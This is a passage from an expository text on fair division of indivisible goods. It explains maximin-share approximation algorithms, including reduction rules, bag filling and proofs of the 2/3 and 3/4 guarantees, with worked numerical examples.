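New tests are also needed for safety. Suppose one of the five agents leaves with the uneven pair {1, 11}. The next uneven pair is {2, 10}. The earlier tests showed that good 11 was worth less than 1/4 to everyone, but good 10 may be worth more than 1/4 to someone. Before offering {2, 10}, the arbitrator must check that nobody accepts the new triple {8, 9, 10}.

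The single-good test is the only one that never needs repeating once it has failed. If every good is worth less than 3/4 to every remaining agent, that stays true after more goods and agents are removed.

At each step, Garg and Taki try the rules in the order single good, middle pair, triple and uneven pair, and apply the first that succeeds. Akrami and colleagues allow any order as long as the uneven pair is tried only after the single good and the triple have failed. Either way, each removal takes away an agent, so the process ends after at most n removals.

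In small instances, the rules may satisfy everyone. The three heirs in the earlier example have these sorted values:

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Share | Needed to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Agent 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6.75 |

All three would accept good 1, and the arbitrator gives it to agent 3. Good 2 is now the most valuable. It is worth 7 to agent 1, who accepts it, but only 5 to agent 2. Only agent 2 and goods 3 to 6 then remain. Good 3 is worth only 4 to her, but with n = 1 the middle pair is the two best remaining goods, worth 4 + 3 = 7. She takes them, and goods 5 and 6 can go to anyone.

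Agent 2's threshold is fixed at three quarters of her original share of 7, so a bundle worth 7 is more than enough. If the threshold were recomputed once she is alone, her share would be the value of all four remaining goods, which is 10, and she would need 7.5.

### What an irreducible instance looks like

Once all four rules fail, the arbitrator knows a good deal about the values of every agent who remains:

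| Bundle that nobody accepts | What follows for every remaining agent |
|---|---|
| {1} | Good 1, and so every good, is worth less than 3/4 |
| {n, n+1} | Good n+1 and every later good are worth less than 3/8 |
| {2n−1, 2n, 2n+1} | Good 2n+1 and every later good are worth less than 1/4 |
| {1, 2n+1} | Goods 1 and 2n+1 are together worth less than 3/4 |

The least valuable good in a bundle is worth at most the bundle's average. So if two goods are together worth less than 3/4, the lesser one is worth less than 3/8, and if three goods are together worth less than 3/4, the least valuable is worth less than 1/4. An agent can therefore value at most n goods at 3/8 or more, and at most 2n goods at 1/4 or more.

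These bounds are relative to the agents' original shares, but they also hold for the current shares because valid reductions never lower an agent's share. A good worth less than 3/4 of an agent's original share is therefore also worth less than 3/4 of her current share.

The two pairs give more information than a limit on each good separately. If an agent values good n at 0.6, she must value good n + 1 at less than 0.15, or she would have accepted the middle pair. An agent who has one very large good must also find all the goods after the first 2n very small. For example, if she values good 1 at 0.7, she must value good 2n + 1 and every later good at less than 0.05.

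An irreducible instance also has at least 2n goods, as Akrami and colleagues show. With fewer, some bundle in each agent's MMS partition would contain at most one good. Since that bundle is worth at least 1, it would have to contain exactly one good, worth at least 1, and the agent would have accepted good 1. If there are exactly 2n goods, the arbitrator can add a good 2n + 1 worth nothing, which changes nobody's share.

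Some instances are irreducible from the start. Suppose two agents value each of sixteen goods at 1. Each agent's maximin share is 8, so an agent can be removed only with a bundle worth at least 6, three quarters of that share, but none of the four bundles is worth more than 3. In such instances, the arbitrator has to build larger bundles.

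## Filling bags one good at a time: the guarantees of 1/2 and 2/3

For the two agents with sixteen equal goods, the arbitrator can put goods into a bag one at a time until one of the agents accepts it. If he promises each agent 7/8 of her share of 8, one of them takes the bag when it holds seven goods. The other gets the remaining nine, which is more than her full share.

### Why small goods cannot run out

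The same method works whenever every good is small compared with a share. With every share scaled to 1, suppose that no agent values any good at more than δ, a number between 0 and 1. The arbitrator can then promise everyone a bundle worth at least 1 − δ:

1. Start with an empty bag and add goods, in any order, until some remaining agent values the bag at 1 − δ or more.
2. Give the bag to one such agent, and remove her and the bag.
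3. Repeat until no agents remain, and give any leftover goods to anyone.

The name "bag filling" and this guarantee come from *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*. Every agent who takes a bag has enough, so the method can fail only if the goods run out while an agent is still waiting. The proof rules this out by adding up how much the bags already taken were worth to that agent.

Suppose agent i is waiting after k other agents have left with bags. Just before the last good went into any of those bags, nobody would accept it, so it was worth less than 1 − δ to her. The last good added at most δ, so she values the finished bag at less than

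(1 − δ) + δ = 1.

All the goods together were worth at least n to her at the start, because she could divide them into n bundles worth at least 1 each. The k bags already taken are worth at most k to her, so the remaining goods are worth at least n − k. This is at least 1, because she is still waiting and k is therefore at most n − 1. If the arbitrator had to put every remaining good into the next bag, she would accept it. Somebody therefore takes the next bag, and this continues until everyone has one.

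The last agent always gets more than the guarantee, because the goods left after n − 1 bags are handed out are worth at least 1 to her, and she can take them all.

### Half of a share

A single large good makes this guarantee nearly useless. If one agent values one good at 0.9, then δ is at least 0.9 and the guarantee is at most a tenth of a share.

The single-good rule solves the problem by letting any agent who values a good at 1/2 or more take it and leave, which doesn't lower anyone else's maximin share. When no such agent remains, every remaining good is worth less than 1/2 to every remaining agent, so bag filling with δ = 1/2 gives each of them at least 1/2. Both steps work however the agents rank the goods, so the arbitrator doesn't need to sort the values first.

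Changing the threshold doesn't improve the guarantee. If agents may leave with a good worth α, those who leave early are sure of α and the others of 1 − α. The guarantee for all agents is the smaller of the two, which is largest when α is 1/2. An agent can also end up with only half her share. If two agents value four goods equally, each agent's share is two goods, but the first to leave takes one and the other gets three.

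A method without bags also guarantees 1/2. In *Approximation Algorithms for Computing Maximin Share Allocations*, Amanatidis and colleagues remove the large goods in much the same way, then let the agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good. Agent i values each good she picks at least as much as the good agent j picks next. To her, j's bundle can therefore exceed her own by at most the value of j's first pick, which is less than 1/2. She values the n bundles at 1 or more on average, and none exceeds her own by more than 1/2, so her own is worth at least 1/2 to her.

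### Two thirds of a share

To guarantee 2/3, the same counting argument needs the last good in each bag to be worth at most 1/3 to every agent still without a bag. The single-good rule only ensures that every good is worth less than 2/3. *Approximating Maximin Share Allocations* (Garg, McGlaughlin and Taki, 2019) closes this gap by adding a second rule and starting the bags differently. The lecture slides *Fair Division w/ Indivisible Items* (Mehta, 2020) present a particularly simple version of this method for ordered instances.

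The second rule is the middle pair, {n, n+1}, which an agent may now take if she values it at 2/3 or more. This is still a valid reduction, because the proof only counts goods. The arbitrator applies both rules until neither works. At that point, for every remaining agent:

- Every good is worth less than 2/3, because nobody accepts good 1.
- Good n + 1 and every later good are worth less than 1/3, because nobody accepts the middle pair.

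At most n goods can therefore be worth 1/3 or more to anyone, one for each remaining agent. Ordinary bag filling may still use these goods badly and leave the last agent with too little. Suppose three agents each value three goods at 14 and thirty goods at 1. Each agent's share is 24, so she needs 16. Neither rule applies, because good 1 is worth 14 and the middle pair is worth 15. The arbitrator might put fifteen small goods into the first bag and then a large one, which brings it to 29. The second bag might get the other two large goods, worth 28. The third agent is then left with fifteen small goods, worth 15 to her.

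To prevent this, the arbitrator first puts each of the n most valuable goods in its own bag, with good k in bag k, and leaves goods n + 1 to m loose. He then fills bags 1 to n in order, adding loose goods one at a time until some remaining agent values the bag at 2/3 or more. In the example, each bag needs only two small goods, and all three agents get 16.

**No finished bag is worth a full share to anyone still waiting.** Good k alone is worth less than 2/3 to everyone, so every bag needs at least one loose good. Before the last loose good went in, the bag was worth less than 2/3 to each remaining agent. That good added less than 1/3, so the finished bag is worth less than

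2/3 + 1/3 = 1

to every agent who doesn't get it.

**The loose goods last until everyone has a bag.** This needs a separate check, because the goods reserved for later bags are not available for the current one. Suppose agent i is waiting after k bags have gone. By the first part, the remaining goods are worth at least n − k to her. Of these, the arbitrator cannot use goods k + 2 to n, which are waiting in the later bags. There are n − k − 1 of them, each worth less than 2/3 to her. If he put all the loose goods into bag k + 1, it would therefore be worth at least

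(n − k) − (2/3)(n − k − 1) = 1 + (n − k − 1)/3

to her. This is at least 1, so she would accept the bag, and somebody must take it by then at the latest. The procedure can therefore fill all n bags, and everyone gets at least 2/3 of her share.

Here is a run with three agents and twelve goods:

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
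| Agent 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each agent can divide the goods into three bundles worth exactly 12 each, so the 2/3 guarantee requires giving each agent a bag they value at 8 or more. No agent values good 1 at more than 7, and all three value the pair {3, 4} at 7, so no agent can leave with either before bag filling starts.

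| Bag | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 7 | 6 | 4 | Nobody accepts |
| {1, 4} | 9 | 9 | 7 | Agent 1 takes it |
| {2} | | 4 | 4 | Nobody accepts |
| {2, 5} | | 7 | 7 | Nobody accepts |
| {2, 5, 6} | | 10 | 10 | Agent 2 takes it |

Agent 2 would also have accepted the first bag, so the arbitrator could have given it to her instead. Agent 3 values the two bags already given away at 7 and 10, both less than her share of 12. She can take all the remaining goods, which are worth 19 to her.

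### How researchers reached 2/3

Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang proved the first 2/3 guarantee in 2014, in the conference version of *Fair Enough*. Their procedure runs in polynomial time only if the number of agents is fixed. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the instance. Amanatidis and colleagues replaced the part of the procedure that caused this limitation with carefully chosen matchings between agents and bundles. Their version runs in polynomial time for any number of agents and guarantees 2/3 − ε, for any positive ε chosen in advance, but it relies on a slow method for approximating the shares.

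Barman and Krishnamurthy avoided approximating the shares. Their procedure sorts the values and hands out the goods from most to least valuable, each time to an agent whose bundle nobody envies. If there is a circle of agents who each prefer the next one's bundle, they pass the bundles around the circle, and everyone in it gains. This guarantees

2n / (3n − 1)

of a share, which is 3/4 for three agents, 20/29 (about 0.69) for ten, and always slightly more than 2/3. The procedure is simple, but the proof is long: it has to compare the bundles of large goods it produces with every other way of dividing those goods.

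The 2018 journal version of *Fair Enough*, by Kurokawa and colleagues, has a completely new proof. Its bound uses the same formula but replaces n with n − 1 when n is even, which raises the guarantee slightly, from 8/11 to 3/4 for four agents. An allocation that meets the bound always exists, and a polynomial-time procedure in the paper gets as close to it as desired.

Garg and colleagues gave up the small gain over 2/3 for a much shorter proof. They also don't need to know the maximin shares. After each removal, they rescale each remaining agent's values so that the remaining goods total n, the current number of agents. Her proportional share is then 1 and her maximin share is at most 1, so a bag worth 2/3 on this scale is worth at least 2/3 of her maximin share. The rest of the proof still works because the two removal rules are safe on any scale, and the count of the departed bags only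 requires that the goods total at least n for her.

Their original version, which differs slightly from the one in Mehta's slides, uses a matching to give away several large goods at once. Its pair consists of the two least valuable goods that at least one agent values at 1/3 or more, and the arbitrator gives a pair away only while there are more than n such goods. Because of that condition, the proof for the middle pair also works here.

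### Where the count fails at 3/4

If the arbitrator raises the promise to 3/4 and changes nothing else, a bag can be worth just under 3/4 to a waiting agent when a loose good worth almost 3/8 goes in. The finished bag may be worth almost

3/4 + 3/8 = 9/8

to her, an eighth more than her share. If n − 1 agents leave with such bags, the count only assures the last agent of

n − (9/8)(n − 1) = (9 − n)/8.

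This is still 3/4 for three agents, but it drops to 5/8 for four and to nothing for nine.

The procedure itself can also fail. Suppose five agents each value ten goods at 14 and sixty goods at 1. Each agent can make five bundles of two large goods and twelve small ones, so her share is 40 and she needs 30. The middle pair is worth only 28. The triple and the uneven pair, which the 2/3 procedure doesn't use, are worth 29 and 15, so they would not help either.

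The arbitrator starts each of the five bags with a large good, leaving the other five large goods loose. If he adds fifteen small goods to the first bag, it is worth 29, and nobody takes it. If he then adds a loose large good, the bag is worth 43, and an agent takes it and gets more than a full share. Four such bags use up all sixty small goods. The two large goods left for the last agent are worth only 28.

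Under the triple rule, good 2n + 1 and every later good are each worth less than 1/4, so a bag whose last good is one of these stays below 3/4 + 1/4 = 1. Only goods n + 1 to 2n can push a bag past a full share. In the example, the arbitrator could avoid this by starting every bag with two large goods and adding two small ones, which would give all five agents exactly 30.

In other instances, however, two goods may be too much for one bag. If an agent values goods 1 and 2 at 0.7 each, she loses 1.4 shares when someone else takes a bag that starts with both. Garg and colleagues concluded from this that their approach seemed able to produce only 2/3. Two of them, Garg and Taki, later overcame the difficulty by choosing which two goods to put together.

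## Starting each bag with two goods: the proof of the 3/4 guarantee

Garg and Taki put the best good in a bag with the worst of the first 2n goods, the second best with the second worst, and so on, so that bag k starts with goods k and 2n + 1 − k. Akrami and colleagues start with the same pairs but normalise the values first. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sort each agent's values, so that all agents rank the goods alike, and scale them so that every share is 1.
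2. Apply the four removal rules until nobody accepts any of the bundles on offer. From here on, n is the number of agents who remain.
3. Normalise the remaining agents' values and sort them again.
4. Start n bags, with goods k and 2n + 1 − k in bag k. Goods 2n + 1 to m stay loose.
5. If some remaining agent values a bag at 3/4 or more, give it to her and remove both. If nobody accepts any bag, add a loose good to one of them. Repeat until every agent has a bag.

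In step 5, the arbitrator may choose any loose good, any bag, and any agent who accepts. Garg and Taki finish one bag before turning to the next, but the proof doesn't depend on that order. Goods that are still loose at the end can go to anyone.

### Why the best good goes with the worst

Suppose an agent values goods 1, 2, 3 and 4 at 7, 5, 4 and 2. Pairing good 1 with good 2 gives pairs worth 12 and 6. Pairing it with good 3 gives 11 and 7, and pairing it with good 4 gives 9 and 9.

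The bags pair the first 2n goods so that the most valuable pair is worth as little as possible. In any other pairing, and for any k, the goods 1 to k cannot all have partners ranked below good 2n + 1 − k, because only k − 1 of the first 2n goods rank that low. At least one of them has a partner ranked at least as high as good 2n + 1 − k, and that pair is worth at least as much as bag k. The same argument from the other end of the ranking shows that the bags also make the least valuable pair worth as much as possible.

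Both facts hold for every agent, even though the agents value the goods differently, because they all rank the goods in the same order. An agent still waiting therefore loses as little as possible when someone else takes the most valuable pair, and the least valuable pair needs as few loose goods as possible.

### Why the removals come before normalising

A removal can undo normalisation by leaving an agent unable to divide the remaining goods into bundles of exactly equal value. Suppose there are three agents, and one of them values six goods at 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. She can make three bundles worth exactly 4 each. If another agent leaves with good 1, which she values at 3, the remaining goods are worth 9 to her and her best division into two bundles gives 4 and 5, so the arbitrator would have to normalise again.

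Doing the removals first avoids this problem. Normalising never raises a good's value relative to the agent's share, so every agent still refuses the four bundles that they all refused before normalising.

### An agent who values no starting pair above one share

Every agent who takes a bag values it at 3/4 or more, so the procedure can fail only if the loose goods run out. Suppose every loose good is in some bag, agent i has no bag, and no remaining agent accepts any of the remaining bags. Each bag already taken went to a different agent, so at least one bag is left, and agent i values it at less than 3/4. All the goods are now in the n bags, so her values for the bags must add up to n, but the proof derives a contradiction by showing that they add up to less.

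Suppose first that she values each starting pair at 1 or less. Then she values every finished bag at 1 or less. A bag that never received a loose good is still a starting pair, so the bound holds by assumption. Any other bag was worth less than 3/4 to her before its last loose good went in, and that good added less than 1/4 because nobody accepted the triple, so the finished bag is worth less than 1 to her.

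One bag is worth less than 3/4 to her, and the other n − 1 are worth at most 1 each, so all the goods together are worth less than

(n − 1) + 3/4 = n − 1/4.

This contradicts the total of n, so she must have received a bag.

Only the triple rule limits a good's value in this argument. The single-good rule is needed earlier, because when it no longer applies, there are at least 2n goods for the bags. The argument also doesn't need normalising, since the contradiction only requires the goods together to be worth at least n to her.

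The five agents who made the 2/3 procedure fail at a threshold of 3/4 are of this kind, because they value every starting pair at 28, below their share of 40.

### An agent who values some pair above one share

Suppose now that agent i values at least one starting pair at more than 1. Here is such an agent in an instance with four agents. To keep the numbers whole, her share is 60 instead of 1, so she accepts a bag worth 45:

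| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 43 | 41 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 1 each |

She can make four bundles worth exactly 60 each: good 1 with seventeen loose goods, goods 2 and 8, goods 3 and 4 with sixteen loose goods, and goods 5, 6 and 7. None of the four rules applies to her, because the bundles they would give her are worth 43, 40, 40 and 44, all below the 45 that makes up 3/4 of her share. The four starting bags are worth 62, 61, 44 and 40 to her. If other agents take the first two, they remove goods she values at 123, which is more than two shares.

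If an agent values a pair at more than 1, she values its larger good at more than 5/8. This is because nobody accepted the middle pair, so good n + 1 and all later goods are each worth less than 3/8 to her, and the smaller good in every bag is one of these. Good 1 is worth at least as much to her as the larger good in the pair, so it is also worth more than 5/8.

The uneven pair {1, 2n+1} now gives a strong bound on the loose goods. Nobody accepted it, so good 2n + 1 and all later goods are worth less than

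3/4 − 5/8 = 1/8

to her. A bag that started below 3/4 is therefore worth less than 7/8 when someone takes it, which leaves her better off than losing a full share. These are the bounds that Garg and Taki use. They hold without normalising.

**Sharper bounds from normalising.** Let v(k) be her value for good k, and suppose that v(k) + v(2n + 1 − k) is more than 1. Then any good from 1 to k, together with any other good up to rank 2n + 1 − k, is also worth more than 1. Two such goods cannot share a bundle of her MMS partition, because every bundle is worth exactly 1. So the goods 1 to k are in k different bundles, and the 2(n − k) + 1 goods from k + 1 to 2n + 1 − k are all in the other n − k bundles. One of those bundles must hold at least three of these goods. The least valuable of the three is worth at most 1/3, so good 2n + 1 − k is also worth at most 1/3.

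The smaller good in the pair is therefore worth at most 1/3, and the larger is worth more than 2/3. As before, the uneven pair limits the value of the loose goods, each of which is now worth less than 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12.

**Three kinds of bag.** Sort the bags by what their starting pairs are worth to her:

| Kind of bag | Starting value | Value when finished |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | More than 1 | Less than 13/12 |
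| Ready | From 3/4 to 1 | At most 1 |
| Light | Less than 3/4 | Less than 5/6 |

Heavy and ready bags never receive loose goods. The arbitrator adds goods only when nobody accepts any bag, and the waiting agent would accept any heavy or ready bag, so other agents must have taken all of these bags before the arbitrator added the first loose good. In a heavy bag, the larger good is worth less than 3/4 to her, by the single-good rule, and the smaller is worth at most 1/3, so the bag is worth less than 13/12. A light bag is worth less than 3/4 before its last good is added, and that good adds less than 1/12, so the final bag is worth less than 5/6.

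Each light bag is thus worth less to her than a full share by more than 1/6, and each heavy bag exceeds a full share by up to 1/12. With enough light bags, the shortfalls offset the excess. But suppose there are thirteen agents and twelve heavy bags. These bounds allow the heavy bags to be worth almost 12 · 13/12 = 13 to her, which is the total value of all the goods. The proof therefore has to show that heavy bags cannot all be so valuable, and that an agent with many of them also has many loose goods.

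### How far the pairs have to shift

Write the larger goods of the bags in one row and the smaller goods in a second row below them. Each column is then a bag. Now move the second row to the right until no column is worth more than 1. In the example, one place is enough:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger goods | 43 | 41 | 24 | 20 |
| Smaller goods | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
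| Total | 62 | 61 | 44 | 40 |
| Smaller goods, moved one place | | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| New total | | 60 | 44 | 40 |

Let s be the smallest number of places that works. Formally, s is the smallest whole number for which

v(k) + v(2n + 1 − k + s) ≤ 1 for every k from s + 1 to n.

Some pair is worth more than 1 without any shift, so s is at least 1.

**The h heavy bags are together worth less than h + s/12.** If h is at most s, this follows because each heavy bag's value exceeds 1 by less than 1/12.

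If h is greater than s, number the heavy bags from 1 to h in the order of their larger goods. Then pair the smaller good of heavy bag 1 with the larger good of heavy bag s + 1, the smaller good of heavy bag 2 with the larger good of heavy bag s + 2, and so on. The larger good in each new pair comes from at least s columns further right, so the pair is worth at most 1 by the definition of s. This makes h − s pairs. The larger goods of the first s heavy bags and the smaller goods of the last s are left over. The former are worth less than 3/4 each and the latter at most 1/3, so together they are worth less than 13s/12. Adding everything up gives less than

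(h − s) + 13s/12 = h + s/12.

In the example, goods 2 and 8 form a new pair worth 60, and goods 1 and 7, worth 43 + 20 = 63, are left over. The two heavy bags are together worth 123, which is below the bound of 120 + 5 = 125.

**There can be few light bags.** Let r be the number of ready bags and t the number of light ones, so that h + r + t = n. If she has no bag at the end, her values for all the bags add up to n, but the bounds say that the total is less than

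(h + s/12) + r + 5t/6 = n + s/12 − t/6.

Both can be true only if t/6 is less than s/12, so t must be less than s/2.

This settles the example, where s is 1. An agent without a bag would have fewer than half a light bag, but the agent in the example has two, so she gets a bag. When s is larger, t may well be less than s/2, so a second count is necessary.

### Enough loose goods for the light bags

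**The loose goods are worth more than s/4 to her.** A shift of s − 1 places is not enough, so for some k from s to n,

v(k) + v(2n − k + s) > 1.

As before, two goods together worth more than 1 cannot share a bundle in a normalised MMS partition. So goods 1 to k lie in k different bundles, and none of these bundles contains another of the first 2n − k + s goods. Only k − s of the first 2n goods remain, so at least s of the k bundles contain just one of the first 2n goods.

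That good is worth less than 3/4 by the single-good rule, but the bundle is worth 1, so the loose goods in each of these s bundles are together worth more than 1/4. In the example, good 1 is the only one of the first eight goods in its bundle, and the other seventeen goods in the bundle are loose.

**Each light bag uses up less than 1/3.** Every bag starts with a value above 1/2. Let bag j be the first heavy bag. Its larger good is worth more than 2/3, and so is the larger good in every earlier bag, so all these bags start above 1/2. The smaller good in bag j is worth more than 1/4, because the pair is worth more than 1 and the larger good is worth less than 3/4. Both goods in every later bag rank higher than this smaller good, so each is worth more than 1/4 and the bag starts above 1/2.

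A light bag therefore starts above 1/2 and finishes below 5/6, so the loose goods in it are worth less than 5/6 − 1/2 = 1/3 to her. Only light bags receive loose goods, and all the loose goods are now in bags. There are fewer than s/2 light bags, so the loose goods are together worth less than

(s/2) · (1/3) = s/6.

But they are worth more than s/4, a contradiction, so she must have received a bag. Every agent therefore gets a bag worth at least 3/4 to her, which proves the guarantee.

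With the sharper bounds, the middle pair is almost unnecessary. Akrami and colleagues use it only to observe that bag n, which starts with goods n and n + 1, is always light. They don't need even this observation, because the bag left for the waiting agent is light in any case. Garg and Taki, who don't normalise, need the middle pair to get the bound of 3/8 on the smaller goods.

The arbitrator doesn't need to know which agents have heavy bags, because only the proof distinguishes the two cases. Agents of both kinds may be waiting at the same time, since each contradiction uses only one agent's own values and the fact that she hasn't accepted a bag.

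### The first proof: three clusters of agents

The original proof appears in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, which Ghodsi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues later published in *Mathematics of Operations Research* (2021). The proof assigns large goods to particular agents instead of placing them in bags that anyone may take. Most agents receive their bundles in two steps. The first gives them goods worth at least 1/2 to them, and the second brings the total up to 3/4.

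To form **Cluster 1**, the algorithm links each agent to every good she values at 1/2 or more, and matches as many agents as possible to goods they are linked to. The cluster is a group of agents who can all receive such a good while everyone outside the group values each of these goods at less than 1/2, so the outsiders lose less than half a share per good. Some agents in the cluster then take one more good that closes their gap, and leave. After this, no remaining small good is enough on its own to close the gap of an agent still in the cluster.

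Few single goods are now worth 1/2 to anyone, so to form the second cluster, the procedure combines smaller goods into pairs worth at least 1/2 to some agent and matches again. Each agent in this cluster receives a good or a pair that the agents in the third cluster value at less than 1/2. The procedure then does another refinement.

The remaining agents form **Cluster 3**. Some of them hold a first instalment, but only provisionally, because another agent in the cluster may later borrow it to complete her bundle.

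Each agent in cluster 3 now values at most one of the remaining goods at 1/4 or more, and no remaining good closes a gap in clusters 1 and 2. The procedure can therefore finish by bag filling, but the choice of who receives each bag matters. Priority goes first to agents in cluster 3 who have no instalment and none worth borrowing, then to cluster 1, then to cluster 2, and finally to the rest of cluster 3.

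Within a cluster, an agent who prefers another's first instalment to her own goes before that other agent. This order exists only if there is no circle of agents who each envy the next. The procedure rules out such circles by choosing, among the matchings that include the most agents, one with the greatest total value. An agent who is still waiting therefore values the first instalment of anyone in her cluster who went before her no more than her own.

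The proof then assumes that an agent is still unsatisfied at the end and derives a contradiction separately for each cluster. In the first cluster, it colours the goods blue or white by how much they may be worth to her and counts them in two ways. In the second cluster, it needs four colours if her gap is less than 1/8.

Starting each bag with two goods avoids most of this work. A bag belongs to nobody until an agent accepts it, so the algorithm doesn't have to compare instalments or maintain a queue. The four removal rules also leave at most 2n large goods, so these fit two to a bag without any matching.

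The paper containing the clustering proof expresses the hope that using more than three clusters would raise the guarantee further, but it describes two obstacles. The proof's removal lemmas cover only pairs of goods. The count for the second cluster uses a graph whose points are goods, and extending it would require hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two points.

### Garg and Taki's shorter proof

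Without normalisation, a bundle in an agent's MMS partition can be worth much more than 1, so two goods worth more than 5/8 each may lie in the same bundle. The argument about the shift then fails, so Garg and Taki count the loose goods differently.

For an agent with at least one heavy bag, let x be the total value that her light bags lack to reach 3/4 each, and let t again be the number of light bags. When another agent takes a light bag, the loose goods in it are worth less to her than the missing amount plus 1/8, because only the last good can overshoot. She therefore gets a bag if the loose goods are worth at least

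x + t/8

to her. In the example with a share of 60, the light bags lack 1 and 5, so x is 6. With t = 2, the loose goods have to be worth 6 + 15 = 21, and they are worth 33.

Garg and Taki rearrange her MMS partition to show that there is always enough. They first split up any two goods worth more than 5/8 that lie in one bundle, by exchanging goods with other bundles while keeping each bundle's value at 1 or more. Then they make each ready bag's pair a separate bundle and merge what is left of the bundles the pair came from. This works for the same reason as removing two goods that are together worth at most a share. The remaining bundles reach 1 only with loose goods, and a case-by-case count shows that these loose goods are worth at least x + t/8.

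Normalising makes the first rearrangement unnecessary, since two goods worth more than 5/8 each cannot fit in a bundle worth exactly 1. It also tightens every bound for an agent with a heavy bag:

| Quantity | Garg and Taki | Akrami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Larger good in a heavy bag | More than 5/8 | More than 2/3 |
| Smaller good in a heavy bag | Less than 3/8 | At most 1/3 |
| Heavy bag | Less than 9/8 | Less than 13/12 |
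| Loose good | Less than 1/8 | Less than 1/12 |
| Finished light bag | Less than 7/8 | Less than 5/6 |

### More than 3/4 when there are few agents

Garg and Taki's count leaves loose goods worth 1/8 unused. The waiting agent takes her own bag as soon as it reaches 3/4, so only t − 1 light bags can overshoot 3/4 and leave fewer loose goods for her. Loose goods worth x + t/8 − 1/8 would therefore be enough, and the proof shows that there is 1/8 more than that. Garg and Taki use this extra 1/8 to raise the guarantee from 3/4 to 3/4 + γ, for a small positive γ.

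Under the higher promise, the uneven pair is unsafe because an agent who stays may now value its two goods at up to 1 + 4γ/3 in total. If the two goods lie in different bundles of her partition, merging the rest of those bundles may give her a bundle worth only 1 − 4γ/3.

The remedy is a dummy good, an imaginary good worth 4γ/3 to every agent who stays. Adding it to the merged bundle brings the bundle back to 1, so no share falls. Nobody ever receives a dummy good, so the proof has to subtract the value of all dummy goods at the end. Garg and Taki add two more kinds of dummy good when they rearrange the partition. There are at most n in total, each worth at most 3γ/2, where n is now the number of agents at the very start. The spare eighth covers them if

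3γn/2 ≤ 1/8,

and the largest γ that satisfies this is 1/(12n). Every instance with n agents therefore has an allocation that gives everyone at least

3/4 + 1/(12n)

of her share.

Akrami and colleagues don't rearrange the partition, so they need dummy goods only for the uneven pairs. They can raise the promise by the smaller of two amounts, to

3/4 + min(1/36, 3/(16n − 4)).

**The term 3/(16n − 4)** comes from agents without heavy bags. At a promise of 3/4 + δ, each loose good is worth less than a third of the promise, so a bag that received loose goods finishes below

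(3/4 + δ) + (1/4 + δ/3) = 1 + 4δ/3.

Suppose n′ agents remain after the removals, and the removals created d dummy goods, each worth less than 4δ/3. Together with the dummy goods, everything is worth n′ to the waiting agent. Her own bag is worth less than 3/4 + δ and the other bags at most 1 + 4δ/3 each, so the total is less than

n′ − 1/4 + δ · (4(n′ + d) − 1)/3.

Each dummy good corresponds to an agent who left, so n′ + d ≤ n. The contradiction therefore still holds as long as δ(4n − 1)/3 ≤ 1/4, or equivalently δ ≤ 3/(16n − 4). The proof for 3/4 left a quarter of a share unused, and this now covers the small excess in each bag.

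**The term 1/36** comes from agents with heavy bags. Suppose three agents remain, no dummy goods exist, and the waiting agent has two heavy bags and one light one. Each heavy bag may be worth almost 13/12 + δ, and her light bag is worth less than 3/4 + δ, so adding up the bags gives a total of less than

35/12 + 3δ.

This contradicts her total of 3 only if δ is at most 1/36.

The two guarantees compare as follows:

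| Agents | Garg and Taki | Akrami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3/4 + 1/60 = 23/30 ≈ 0.767 | 3/4 + 1/36 = 7/9 ≈ 0.778 |
| 20 | 3/4 + 1/240 = 181/240 ≈ 0.754 | 3/4 + 3/316 = 60/79 ≈ 0.759 |

For up to seven agents, 1/36 is no larger than the other term, so the newer guarantee is exactly 7/9, the fraction that Huang and Zhou later proved for any number of agents. With three agents, both formulas give 7/9, but Akrami and colleagues cite better existing guarantees of 11/12 for three agents and 4/5 for four, so the new formula improved on earlier results only for five or more agents. For large n, its gain over 3/4 is about 2.25 times that of Garg and Taki, but both gains shrink towards zero as n grows.

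## Running the procedure when the shares are unknown, and checking the result

The procedure begins by scaling each agent's values so that her maximin share is 1. The arbitrator must know the share to do this, and nobody has a fast method for finding it. He can still guarantee exactly 3/4 by starting from a number known to be at least as large as the share and lowering it when a run fails.

### Why a share is hard to compute

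Computing a share is NP-hard even with two agents, because it includes the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. With two agents, the difficulty comes from numbers with many digits. If an agent's values are whole numbers that add up to 1,000, the arbitrator can go through the goods one by one and list every total that some bundle reaches. The list never has more than 1,001 entries, and the largest total that is at most 500 is the agent's share. If the values have thirty digits, the list can double in length with every good.

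With many agents, computing a maximin share is hard even when the values are small numbers. In the 3-Partition problem, 3n whole numbers between T/4 and T/2 add up to nT, and the question is whether they can be split into n groups that each add up to T. This is NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. If an agent values 3n goods at these numbers, her share is T exactly when such a split exists.

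### Estimating the share from below

The same problem arises in scheduling, where the goods are jobs, the bundles are identical machines, and the aim is to maximize the time before any machine finishes. Woeginger (1997), in *A Polynomial-Time Approximation Scheme for Maximizing the Minimum Machine Completion-Time*, gave the first approximation scheme for it. For any fixed ε > 0, the scheme finds a division whose worst bundle is worth at least 1 − ε times the worst bundle in the best possible division.

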